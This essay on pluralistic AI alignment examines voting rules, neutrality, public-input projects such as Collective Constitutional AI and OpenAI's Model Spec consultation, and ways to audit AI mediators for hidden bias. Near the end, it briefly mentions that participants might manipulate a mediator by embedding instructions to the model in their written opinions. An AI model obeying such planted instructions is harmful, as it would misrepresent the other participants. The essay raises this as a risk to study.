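Standing, meaning whose values count, can change the result even when the counting rule stays the same. None of the five people discussing the voting age is 16, and under the Borda count, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If two 16-year-olds joined the group and ranked the drafts as A's supporters do, A would win by 10 points to 9. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and that future generations, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive, can't take part. Animals also have interests, which somebody would have to represent.

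How a system measures values matters because people don't have one consistent set of views for it to find. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her opinion of how she should drive would save energy, and either could be said to follow her values. This problem is just as bad in research on how much people value the future. A review of 41 studies found discount rates from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worth nothing. Differences in how the researchers measured preferences explained part of that range.

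Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because its answers will depend on whose views it consults and how. Baum concludes that the choice between following society's views and programming in a fixed ethical theory may matter less than it seems. An AI that maximises welfare and an AI that follows public opinion may behave alike if both count future people, and very differently if only one does.

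This is a good point about future people, but it goes too far as a general claim. A designer who gives each of the five people one vote makes a contestable choice about fairness, but doesn't choose the voting age, as a designer who programmed in "16" would. The same rule would keep it at 18 if one of the three supporters changed sides. Baum accepts that following people's views can reduce how far designers impose their own, and that reduction is a mediator's main purpose.

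### Neutrality as a matter of degree

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about political bias. They argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are political views too. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the idea of neutrality puts tolerance and civility ahead of other values. No one can fully check whether a system is neutral either, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

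"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It" uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describes eight ways to approximate it. The paper compares them on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and finds that none has all five.

| Technique | What the system or its developer does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
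| Refusal | Declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Gives related facts but no direct answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labels the bias in each answer | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Gives similar answers whoever is asking | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Gives each user a system that shares their outlook | Safety, fairness |
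| System transparency | Describes the system's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offers systems with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

Many of these techniques suit a chatbot better than a mediator. Five people who need one shared statement can't each have a system that reflects their outlook, though they could compare the drafts that win under several rules.

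Even if no system can be perfectly neutral, people can often tell which of two systems is closer to it. Fisher and colleagues don't offer a single measure for this, but many comparisons don't need one. For example, a chatbot that writes campaign leaflets for both parties is more even-handed than one that refuses to help one of them. When there are two clear sides, maximum equal approval gives a more exact test. Favouring tolerance is also a much weaker bias than favouring a party, just as a football referee can favour players who would rather follow the rules than fight without favouring either team.

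### When does a rule impose somebody's outlook?

Even if the mediator embodies contested ideals that its designers chose, the designers have not necessarily imposed their worldview, because the participants may have good reasons of their own to accept the same rule.

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that people in a free society would always hold different but reasonable beliefs about how to live. He hoped they could still agree on principles for particular purposes, such as running a state, each for reasons drawn from their own religion or philosophy. He called this an overlapping consensus. Unlike a truce, it would hold even if one side became strong enough to win.

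The five people might agree on a rule for their mediator for different reasons. Suppose the rule is to rank the drafts, publish the winner and print any objections below it. The shop assistant likes having an equal say. The teacher likes having one rule for everybody, and the father is glad that no one's worries will be left out. The youth worker wants a record that people can revisit when new evidence arrives. The accountant, who distrusts Labour, likes a count that anyone can check. They can all accept the rule without sharing the outlook of the designers who proposed it.

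Gabriel applies Rawls's idea to AI, treating alignment as a problem that is "political not metaphysical". He argues that designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it in. Even someone who had found that theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into powerful technology would impose it on them.

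Gabriel thinks human rights may already have this kind of support across cultures. But the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid things, such as violence against individuals, and give little guidance about what an AI should aim for. Agreement on broader principles can be shallow. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but disagreed about what these meant and how to apply them. Industry had written the largest share of the documents, so the people AI affects may not agree on these principles.

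Another approach is to consider what people would choose if they couldn't favour themselves. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. If you didn't know which of the five people you were, draft A would give you an average score of 6, but a two in five chance of 0. Draft B would give you an average of 5.4, and never less than 5. Someone who maximises the average would choose A, while someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome would choose B. The veil stops people from choosing a rule because it favours them, but it doesn't determine which rule is fair.

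*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. People behind a veil of ignorance, who didn't know their own position, more often chose principles for AI that prioritised the worst off, and more often endorsed that choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference, rather than politics or attitudes to risk. So some disagreement about rules probably comes from people knowing which rule will help them. But not everyone behind the veil chose the same principles, so an AI that followed the majority's choice would still be favouring the majority's values.

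In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) define alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two common targets, following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because they think neither gives enough guidance when an AI affects several parties and the usual justification for both is of the wrong kind. They argue that developers owe a justification to everyone the system affects, so an AI should follow principles that come out of a fair process. For example, if a shop assistant asks an AI to write a statement that affects the accountant, the shop assistant's request doesn't justify that statement to the accountant.

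### A test that current methods fail

A developer could judge whether a justification is good enough by asking, as Schuster and Kilov (2025) do in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, whether people who reasonably disagree with an AI's answer still have good reason to accept it. Those people might think the AI is more likely to be right than they are, as passengers do with a pilot. Or they might accept the way it reached the answer, as voters do when their candidate loses a fair election.

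Schuster and Kilov argue that collecting moral judgements from crowds, RLHF and Constitutional AI all fail to show that an AI's controversial moral judgements are right or to make them politically legitimate. Researchers can check a system that recognises blurred faces against photographs of known people, but they have no such check for these judgements. In a referendum on whether past drug abuse should affect a patient's place on the waiting list for an organ, voters would know what they were voting for and how their votes counted. But people who judge hundreds of imaginary transplant cases for an AI don't know what policy it will learn from them.

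The Habermas Machine does better, because participants read and rank the final drafts. But its simulated election, which discards most drafts before anyone reads them, has much the same flaw as the transplant system.

Part of Schuster and Kilov's test is too strict. They say a method fails if even one affected person has no good reason to accept it, and that someone might simply believe such decisions require public deliberation. They think everyone plausibly has reason to accept the basic structure of a democracy, but a convinced monarchist may not. A more useful test is whether each person could accept the rule as fair, given that the others also have to live with it.

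By that test, it matters a great deal when the designers choose the rule. The five people could reasonably accept either the Schulze method, which picks A, or maximin, which picks B. But if the designers chose the Schulze method after seeing the scores, because they wanted votes at 16, the accountant would have good reason to object, since the designers would have used a fair rule to impose their own answer.

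### A duty that is not open to a vote

Some people can't treat certain questions as matters of preference. For example, a bakery's staff might use an AI mediator to agree on a weekend rota when one baker keeps the Sabbath and will not work on Saturdays. She accepts that her colleagues may vote on the rota, but she doesn't accept that a vote could release her from a religious duty.

Suppose an AI chooses between two work rotas by adding up the scores that staff give each one. One employee has a duty not to work on Saturdays. Rota 1 has everybody working some Saturdays, while rota 2 has her work Sundays instead. She scores rota 1 at 0 and rota 2 at 10, and each of her six colleagues scores them at 8 and 7. Rota 2 wins by 52 points to 48. But if she had twelve colleagues with the same mild preference, rota 1 would win by 96 to 94, even though her duty would be the same.

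The scale is part of the problem, because someone who likes to sleep late on Saturdays could also report a 0. Baum discusses "protected" values like the baker's, which people refuse to trade against anything else. A system that treats these values as infinitely strong has no answer when two duties conflict, but capping their strength misrepresents the people who hold them. Maximin would protect the baker no matter how many colleagues she had, but it would also give a veto to anyone willing to report a 0.

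A better solution is for the staff to agree first that no rota may require anyone to break a religious duty, and then vote on the rotas that remain. Her colleagues might accept this rule because they are religious themselves, because they value freedom of conscience, or because they want the same protection for their own commitments. Agreement of this kind, where people support the same rule for different reasons, is called an overlapping consensus. She can join it without conceding that her duty was ever up for a vote.

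The Saturday exemption works because the baker's duty concerns only her own conduct. Another baker might believe that God forbids anyone to open a shop on the Sabbath. Exempting him from Saturday work wouldn't meet his objection, since the shop would still open. Schuster and Kilov, following Rawls, count a moral outlook as reasonable only if it is compatible with basic liberal values, such as individual rights and tolerance of other ways of life. His demand to close the shop fails that test. Mouffe's democracy would also have a limit here, because it excludes people who reject its basic terms.

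The original argument's conclusion is therefore true in his case. The system is aligned to values he rejects, and those values prevailed over his before anyone counted a vote. His colleagues may be right to overrule him, but they can't truthfully say the procedure was neutral.

He may still have reasons to go along with the result, such as keeping the peace or keeping his job. But the mediator's statement should say that the staff adopted the rota over his objection. A statement beginning "We all agree" would have him endorse what he believes to be a sin, which is worse than a vote recording that he lost.

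### What can "aligned with the group" mean?

Revel and Pénigaud deny that a group has a pre-existing will that the right method could measure. Their view challenges a reply a developer could make, that the mediator is aligned with the group as a whole and not with any theory of fairness. One of their reasons is that the same ballots can produce different winners under different voting rules. The five people's rankings, for example, gave A under the Schulze method and B under the Borda count. Nobody had misread a ballot, and no further fact about the five people shows which draft the group "really" wanted.

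The same people may also vote differently in secret than in public, because a secret ballot protects them from pressure and a public vote makes them answer for their choices. Revel and Pénigaud see no reason to call one result the true will of the group and the other a distortion.

Some statements are still better than others. In their account, a reasonable picture of what a group wants has to respond to changes in its members' views, and it can be wrong. A statement that all five people reject is a bad picture of the group under any sensible procedure. But there may be several good statements, as with drafts A and B.

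"Aligned with the group" can mean that a statement is faithful to what the members said, that it came from a procedure they accept, and that they recognise it as their own. Revel and Pénigaud consider recognition the most important. In their view, a statement is legitimate because people can endorse or reject it after reflection.

Recognition is a weak test by itself, because AI can influence it. In the British study of writing assistance, people often preferred an AI's version of their opinion even though it made them seem more extreme. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that someone could manipulate society's values to change the AI systems that follow them. Even a perfectly fair count of people's views wouldn't detect this, because people would sincerely hold the manipulated views.

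A statement can also serve some members better than others. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. The vague draft B is aligned enough for the teacher, who scored it 6. The three people who wanted votes at 16 lose out, because they got a sentence about having more say instead.

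### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps the trouble comes from using people's present views, which contain mistakes. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. He wanted to stop programmers from imposing their own morality, since they don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else.

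Extrapolation could settle some of the dispute over the voting age. If the youth worker and the teacher had perfect information about turnout, they might stop disagreeing about what younger voters would do. The father might resolve his doubts after a few more years of thought. But some pluralists would expect values to conflict no matter how much people knew. If they are right, the AI would still need a rule for combining people's wishes.

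Yudkowsky's proposal already contains part of an ideal for how to weigh people's values. The AI would start with a procedure he called the "initial dynamic", and he suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Someone who believes in one person, one vote could reject the idea that stronger and clearer preferences should count for more.

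The starting procedure also has to specify whose wishes to extrapolate and how. Yudkowsky preferred to model people as developing together, because he thought company would encourage niceness. Baum replies that groups also produce conformity and favouritism, and that philosophers have done much of their best work largely alone. More reflection also doesn't reliably lead to conclusions that most people would welcome. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out.

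To extrapolate the wishes of the baker who keeps the Sabbath, an AI may have to assume whether she would still believe in God if she knew more. If it assumes she wouldn't, it will discard her duty as a factual mistake; otherwise it will preserve it. Her extrapolated wishes therefore depend on an answer to the long-disputed question of whether God exists.

The starting procedure determines who people's wiser selves are and how they decide. This is true even if, as a defender could reply, those selves would be free to replace the procedure with a better one.

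### Choosing a procedure for choosing procedures

The same difficulty arises when a group tries to choose its own rule. Suppose the five people see the scores, then vote on whether to use the Schulze method or maximin. The three supporters of voting at 16 prefer the Schulze method because it picks A, and the other two prefer maximin. Under majority vote, the group adopts the Schulze method and A wins. If the group had required unanimity, it would have adopted neither rule and produced no statement. So the group needs a rule for choosing the rule, then another for choosing that one, and so on without end.

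Gabriel acknowledges that any plan to vote on the principles AI should follow faces this "prospect of regress". He replies that people can compare proposals in public debate and support the ones that do best. Citing the economist Amartya Sen, he says that there will probably never be a perfect way to turn individual values into a collective decision, and that making rules is an art. This reply rejects the assumption that a decision procedure is justified only if another procedure has approved it, though it doesn't refute the regress. When people settle on rules for meetings and card games, they stop once nobody involved has a serious objection, without holding an infinite series of votes.

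Winning under its own terms does little to justify a rule. Majority rule can win a majority vote, but a dictator would also choose dictatorship. A rule would be more convincing if several different methods of choosing all led to it. The five people are much more likely to find such a rule before they have seen any drafts, when none of them knows which rule will help their side.

A group can also begin with an imperfect procedure and correct it later. American women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them, which Baum cites as an example of how a process depends on the way it began. But it also shows that an unfair procedure can produce a fairer one. That change took a long campaign by people who had no vote, so a group that hopes to correct its rules needs to let outsiders and losers challenge them. LaCroix comes close to this view, as do Schuster and Kilov, in holding that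 people must be able to contest alignment over time.

After a procedure is chosen, somebody still has to interpret what it produces. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied in a particular case. Razeghi cites findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train AI, the written principles conflict or don't favour either answer. The five people, for example, might all accept the principle that their statement must report minority objections fairly. The accountant objects that Labour is changing the voting age for its own benefit. The principle doesn't settle whether to report this as an objection or leave it out as an unproven accusation, so the mediator, or whoever checks its work, must decide.

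## Who should choose the rules, and how can hidden bias be found?

Before the five people who disagree about the voting age write a word, somebody has already made several choices that affect their group statement. For any AI mediator, someone has to decide:

- what question to ask ("Should the voting age fall to 16?" or "How should young people have a say in politics?")
- who takes part, and whether that includes any 16-year-olds
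- which categories to use, such as whether a demand for a referendum counts as a view of its own or as a vote against
- what evidence participants see, such as the turnout figures from Austria
- which language model writes the drafts
- which aggregation rule picks the winner
- when to stop, and whether the process may end without a statement
- who has to respond if the accountant complains that the statement misreports the group

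Designers usually make all eight decisions, though they could share some. The five people are poorly placed to compare language models, but they have a much better claim to choose the question, the counting rule and the stopping point, because the statement will be made in their name. Someone still has to decide how the group will make these choices, but the group can start with an imperfect procedure and correct it.

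### Varied answers and shared authority

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism from procedural pluralism. A system has outcome pluralism if its answers cover several views or match the spread of opinion. It has procedural pluralism if the people it affects have authority over matters such as the framing of the problem, the categories, the evidence, the aggregation rule and appeals. A slate of five statements about abortion offers variety, but participants have little authority if researchers chose the question, the number of statements and the method.

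The choice of categories is the easiest of these decisions to overlook. In one of Mushkani's examples, 30 community organisations took part in a two-year project to make an image generator produce images of more inclusive public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The training method needed a winner from each pair, so majority votes turned judgements on several criteria into a single preference. People favoured the trained model's images more often than the original's, but many comparisons ended in a neutral verdict. A neutral verdict might mean that the two images' strengths balanced out, or that a picture can't show whether a square is safe, but a method that learns only from winners and losers can't use that information.

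Another project trained a model on people's ratings of 60 locations and applied it to about 45,000 street images. Participants associated inclusivity with acceptance and belonging, among other things, but the model could score streets only by their appearance. Residents might be able to dispute a street's score but not the assumption that a photograph can measure belonging.

These projects show that people can supply thousands of judgements without controlling what the system does with them. Mushkani, who worked on the projects, presents them as illustrations. They don't show how often such problems occur, or that sharing authority leads to better systems.

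Mushkani also separates forms of participation by the power they give people. Consultation lets people speak, and co-design gives them influence over the categories or the way of working. Delegated authority lets them make a particular decision. A veto lets them stop a release under stated conditions, while a right of appeal requires a named person to answer their objection. Under binding review, a decision can't go ahead until the review is complete.

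Giving people more power over the rules also gives them more work. They may get tired of being consulted, especially if they are unpaid, so Mushkani wants organisers to pay participants and limit the decisions they ask them to make. The five people would probably rather choose one counting rule than attend several meetings about procedure.

### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to let the public help choose a model's principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans use Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers kept the principles with broad support across Polis's opinion groups and used them to train a model with Constitutional AI. For comparison, they trained another model on principles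 written by Anthropic.

The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers the project, the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that it performed as well or better overall, and describes this as a step towards more democratic alignment.

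So letting the public write the principles doesn't have to make a model worse. But the reduction in bias came from the content of the principles, and a company could have written the same principles without the public. The stronger reason to involve the public is that people have a claim to influence a system they use. A bias test can't measure whether the project satisfied that claim.

The organisers still made most of the decisions. They chose the participants, the model and the tests, supplied some opening statements, screened the proposals, set the level of support a principle needed and reworded the successful principles for training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that principles chosen by most participants would govern the model even when the people using it disagreed with them. Requiring support from several opinion groups makes such disagreement less likely, but a small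 group can still lose every vote.

OpenAI funded similar experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, these ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising issues. The survey concludes that developers have explored such methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises projects that gathered feedback from more varied groups of people for giving them no power over the final model.

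### What OpenAI asked, and what it changed

In 2025, OpenAI used public input to revise the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the process. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, read prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

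The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it may seem. Participants did not review the document and could only rank responses that OpenAI had prepared. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

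OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. This was slower, but it revealed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method did not. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy and product plans. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

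OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the announcement, describes one change that OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec already allowed persuasive political content for a general audience. The new wording, which appears in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), adds that this applies whatever the subject, including a particular politician, party or campaign. Many participants also wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a huge scale. A large share wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had better safeguards. The October version still restricted both.

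The best-documented result of the public input is a clearer sentence in OpenAI's Model Spec, and it is hard to say what changed in the models. OpenAI said in March 2026 that training can lag behind the Model Spec and that its models don't yet fully follow it. In the company's own tests, newer models follow the rules better than older ones, but these tests don't isolate the effect of public input. A simple test would be to ask models trained before and after the change for speeches supporting named candidates, although other changes in training could also affect the answers.

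The Model Spec's structure also limits what the public can influence. Users can override some rules, such as those about style, but not "root" rules, such as the ban on targeted political manipulation. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt proposals about rules with higher authority. This is understandable for rules that prevent serious harm, but it gives the public the most influence over behaviour that users can already change themselves. The public can still have some influence on root rules, since the new sentence about politicians and parties clarifies one of them.

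In a January follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) made people's reasons easier to inspect by publishing criteria for a good response, which participants in the same study had rated from −10 to 10. Participants wrote some of the criteria, and the others were ready-made. The full dataset contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a shorter version usually keeps four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (men having several wives) in rural Senegal, for example, the full list includes both a request to avoid religious commentary and a request for relevant Islamic context, but the short list includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Because they published both versions, anyone can check what the short one leaves out.

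To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses were compared, individuals ranked the one that scored higher on the criteria above the other slightly more than 60% of the time. The crowd's average ranking did so about 75% of the time, so the criteria predicted the average ranking better than individual rankings.

Even here, the scoring rule can favour the organisers' ideas over the participants'. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 8. Its weight is 8 × 2, or 16. If a participant writes a new criterion and rates it 8, its weight is only 8, because nobody else saw it. (People probably rate their own ideas highly, which would reduce the difference.)

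Hitzig and colleagues offer the data for studying disagreement and comparing models with what people want. OpenAI doesn't have to follow the criteria. According to its March 2026 account, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, a broad group of staff approves the final version, and public feedback is one of several influences. In Mushkani's terms, OpenAI has consulted the public but kept the power to decide.

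### Ways to check a mediator

People can't govern a system well if they don't know what it is doing. An outsider can learn a lot without seeing inside the model by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so comparing one answer from each of two versions shows almost nothing. A tester should first run the same input many times. Suppose the accountant's paragraph comes first in 20 runs and last in another 20, with nothing else changed. If 14 statements in the first set mention a referendum and only 5 in the second do, the difference is probably not due to chance.

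| Check | What it can detect | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the underlying model | Dependence on one model's habits or outlook | Facilitators, writing assistants and AI representatives |
| Shuffle the inputs | An advantage for whoever comes first or last | Summaries of news articles |
| Reverse the stances | Better treatment of one side | Chatbots answering political questions |
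| Add duplicate drafts | A winner that depends on the number of near-copies | Data for training reward models |
| Publish rejected candidates | The stage at which a view disappeared | Proposed for mediators; OpenAI has published criteria its short list left out |
| Let participants correct predictions about themselves | Errors in the predicted votes | Proposed for mediators; users can already correct their agents on Habermolt |

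Swapping the model can't reveal a slant that all the models share, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies shifted people's posts in broadly similar directions. To catch an omission that all three models make, such as leaving out the referendum, a tester also needs to compare their drafts with what the five people wrote.

Shuffling the opinions to test whether their order matters takes little work. Five opinions have 120 possible orders, but a tester can start with five of them, putting each person's opinion first once. If order does matter, the mediator could draft from several orders and pool the results, which would spread the advantage among the participants even if it didn't remove it.

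Reversing the stances is harder to do well. For a chatbot, a tester can compare essays supporting each party, as Anthropic did. For a mediator, the tester needs a mirror-image group, in which three people oppose letting 16-year-olds vote and two support it, with arguments as good as the originals. Otherwise, a difference between the statements might come from the arguments rather than the model. The accountant's view has no obvious mirror image, since somebody can want a referendum whichever way they would vote in it.

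The effect of duplicates depends on the counting rule. In the five people's rankings, each extra copy of the clumsy draft C would add five points to draft B's Borda count but only three to draft A's. Under the Schulze method, A would win no matter how many copies were added. A tester should also try near-copies, because people may not rank two slightly different drafts next to each other.

Publishing the rejected drafts would help to find the cause of an omission. If none of the Habermas Machine's 64 drafts mentioned a referendum, the cause would be the drafting. If ten did but none of those reached the final four, the cause would be the predictions or the count. Showing the accountant her predicted ranking could then show which one it was. People may not correct their predicted rankings, though, since few Habermolt users ever revised their agents' opinions.

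Publishing the system's instructions allows other tests. Researchers used Grok's published instructions to trace its slant on abortion posts to a single line. A council that buys an AI mediator could require published instructions in the contract.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes recording which contributions led to each clause of a statement. Similar wording is poor evidence of influence, since two people may make the same point independently, so the system would also remove a contribution and rewrite the clause to see whether it changed. Bakker and colleagues ran a similar test by leaving some members' opinions out of the drafting, but they measured those members' approval of the whole statement. Zaghouani would also add near-duplicate contributions to see whether the system started crediting the wrong people.

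Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them and ask for other wordings. Each person would get 3 + 2 × (1 − *p*) challenges per round, where *p* is the share of participants who hold a similar view, so people with less common views would get more. In Zaghouani's example, 12 of 200 people want a transport policy to require wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Each would get almost five challenges, compared with four for someone whose view half the participants share.

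Zaghouani suggests requiring about 20% of participants for a veto, which would be 40 people here. The 12 could ask for better wording but couldn't force the whole group to reconsider. Lowering the threshold to 6% would give that power to them and to any other dozen people who wanted to delay the policy. Nobody has yet tested the plan. Zaghouani estimates that computing for 50,000 participants would cost about $800, but that human facilitators would need more than 24 hours to review the results. People's time may therefore limit these checks more than money does.

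Participants can also try to manipulate a mediator through what they write, for example by including instructions to the model in their opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) investigates this risk.

### Advice or a binding decision?

People who argue about whether decisions should be binding may have different decisions in mind. A mediator's statement could bind the public, as it would if Parliament had to enact whatever the five people agreed. Or the participants' decisions about the mediator could bind its designers, for example if a council had to use the counting rule that residents chose.

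The case against letting an AI's statement bind the public is strong. Enríquez and colleagues want to keep language models away from formal democratic decisions and use them to help citizens find information, discuss politics and hold leaders to account. Revel and Pénigaud also reject binding use. People can ignore a bad statement if it is only advice, but they would find it much harder to undo a law based on a mistaken prediction of the teacher's vote.

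None of this is a reason to deny participants binding power over the mediator. A council could promise to use the question, counting rule and stopping point that residents choose, while still treating the final statement as advice. If the residents chose badly, no law would have changed, and they could change the rule next time.

It is harder to say whose decision should bind a company whose models have users all over the world. The 1,000 people in OpenAI's study had no mandate from everyone else, and they all had to read English. The study asked for their preferences on specific prompts, not for a judgement about trade-offs between principles or wider social effects. If their preferences had been binding, OpenAI might have had to allow political messages aimed at particular groups of voters, and the people receiving those messages had no say. OpenAI's refusal is easy to defend on these grounds.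 But better selection of participants and more time for discussion would answer some of these objections, so the objections don't justify leaving the company with the final say forever.

Advisory input risks making decisions look legitimate after somebody has already taken them. A company can choose the prompts, keep control of the result and then announce that the public largely agrees with it. Zaghouani warns against "extracting the appearance of consent" and thinks organisers shouldn't use such a system where participants have no real influence over the outcome. OpenAI lists legitimacy as a limitation of its own study because people may find the automated steps hard to interpret.

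I think this objection is partly right about OpenAI. The company published its data and explained why it turned down popular proposals, which makes its choices much easier to criticise. But an 80% rate of agreement can't show that the public had influence, since the figure would have been the same if OpenAI had ignored every answer. Influence can be seen only where the public and the company disagree, and on tailored political content the company's view prevailed, though that may well have been the right decision.

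Organisers can give participants' advice more influence without promising to follow all of it. Before anyone takes part, they can publish which decisions are still open and what would change their minds. They can commit to answering every well-supported proposal they reject, and let an independent panel delay a release until they do. Mushkani counts a documented right to pause a release, or to get a response from a named decision-maker, as evidence that participants have real authority.

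It also matters when people are consulted. Suppose a council has already decided to campaign for votes at 16, and asks the five people only how to explain the change to residents. The accountant could read every rejected draft and correct every prediction, but would never get to say that the change should wait for a referendum.
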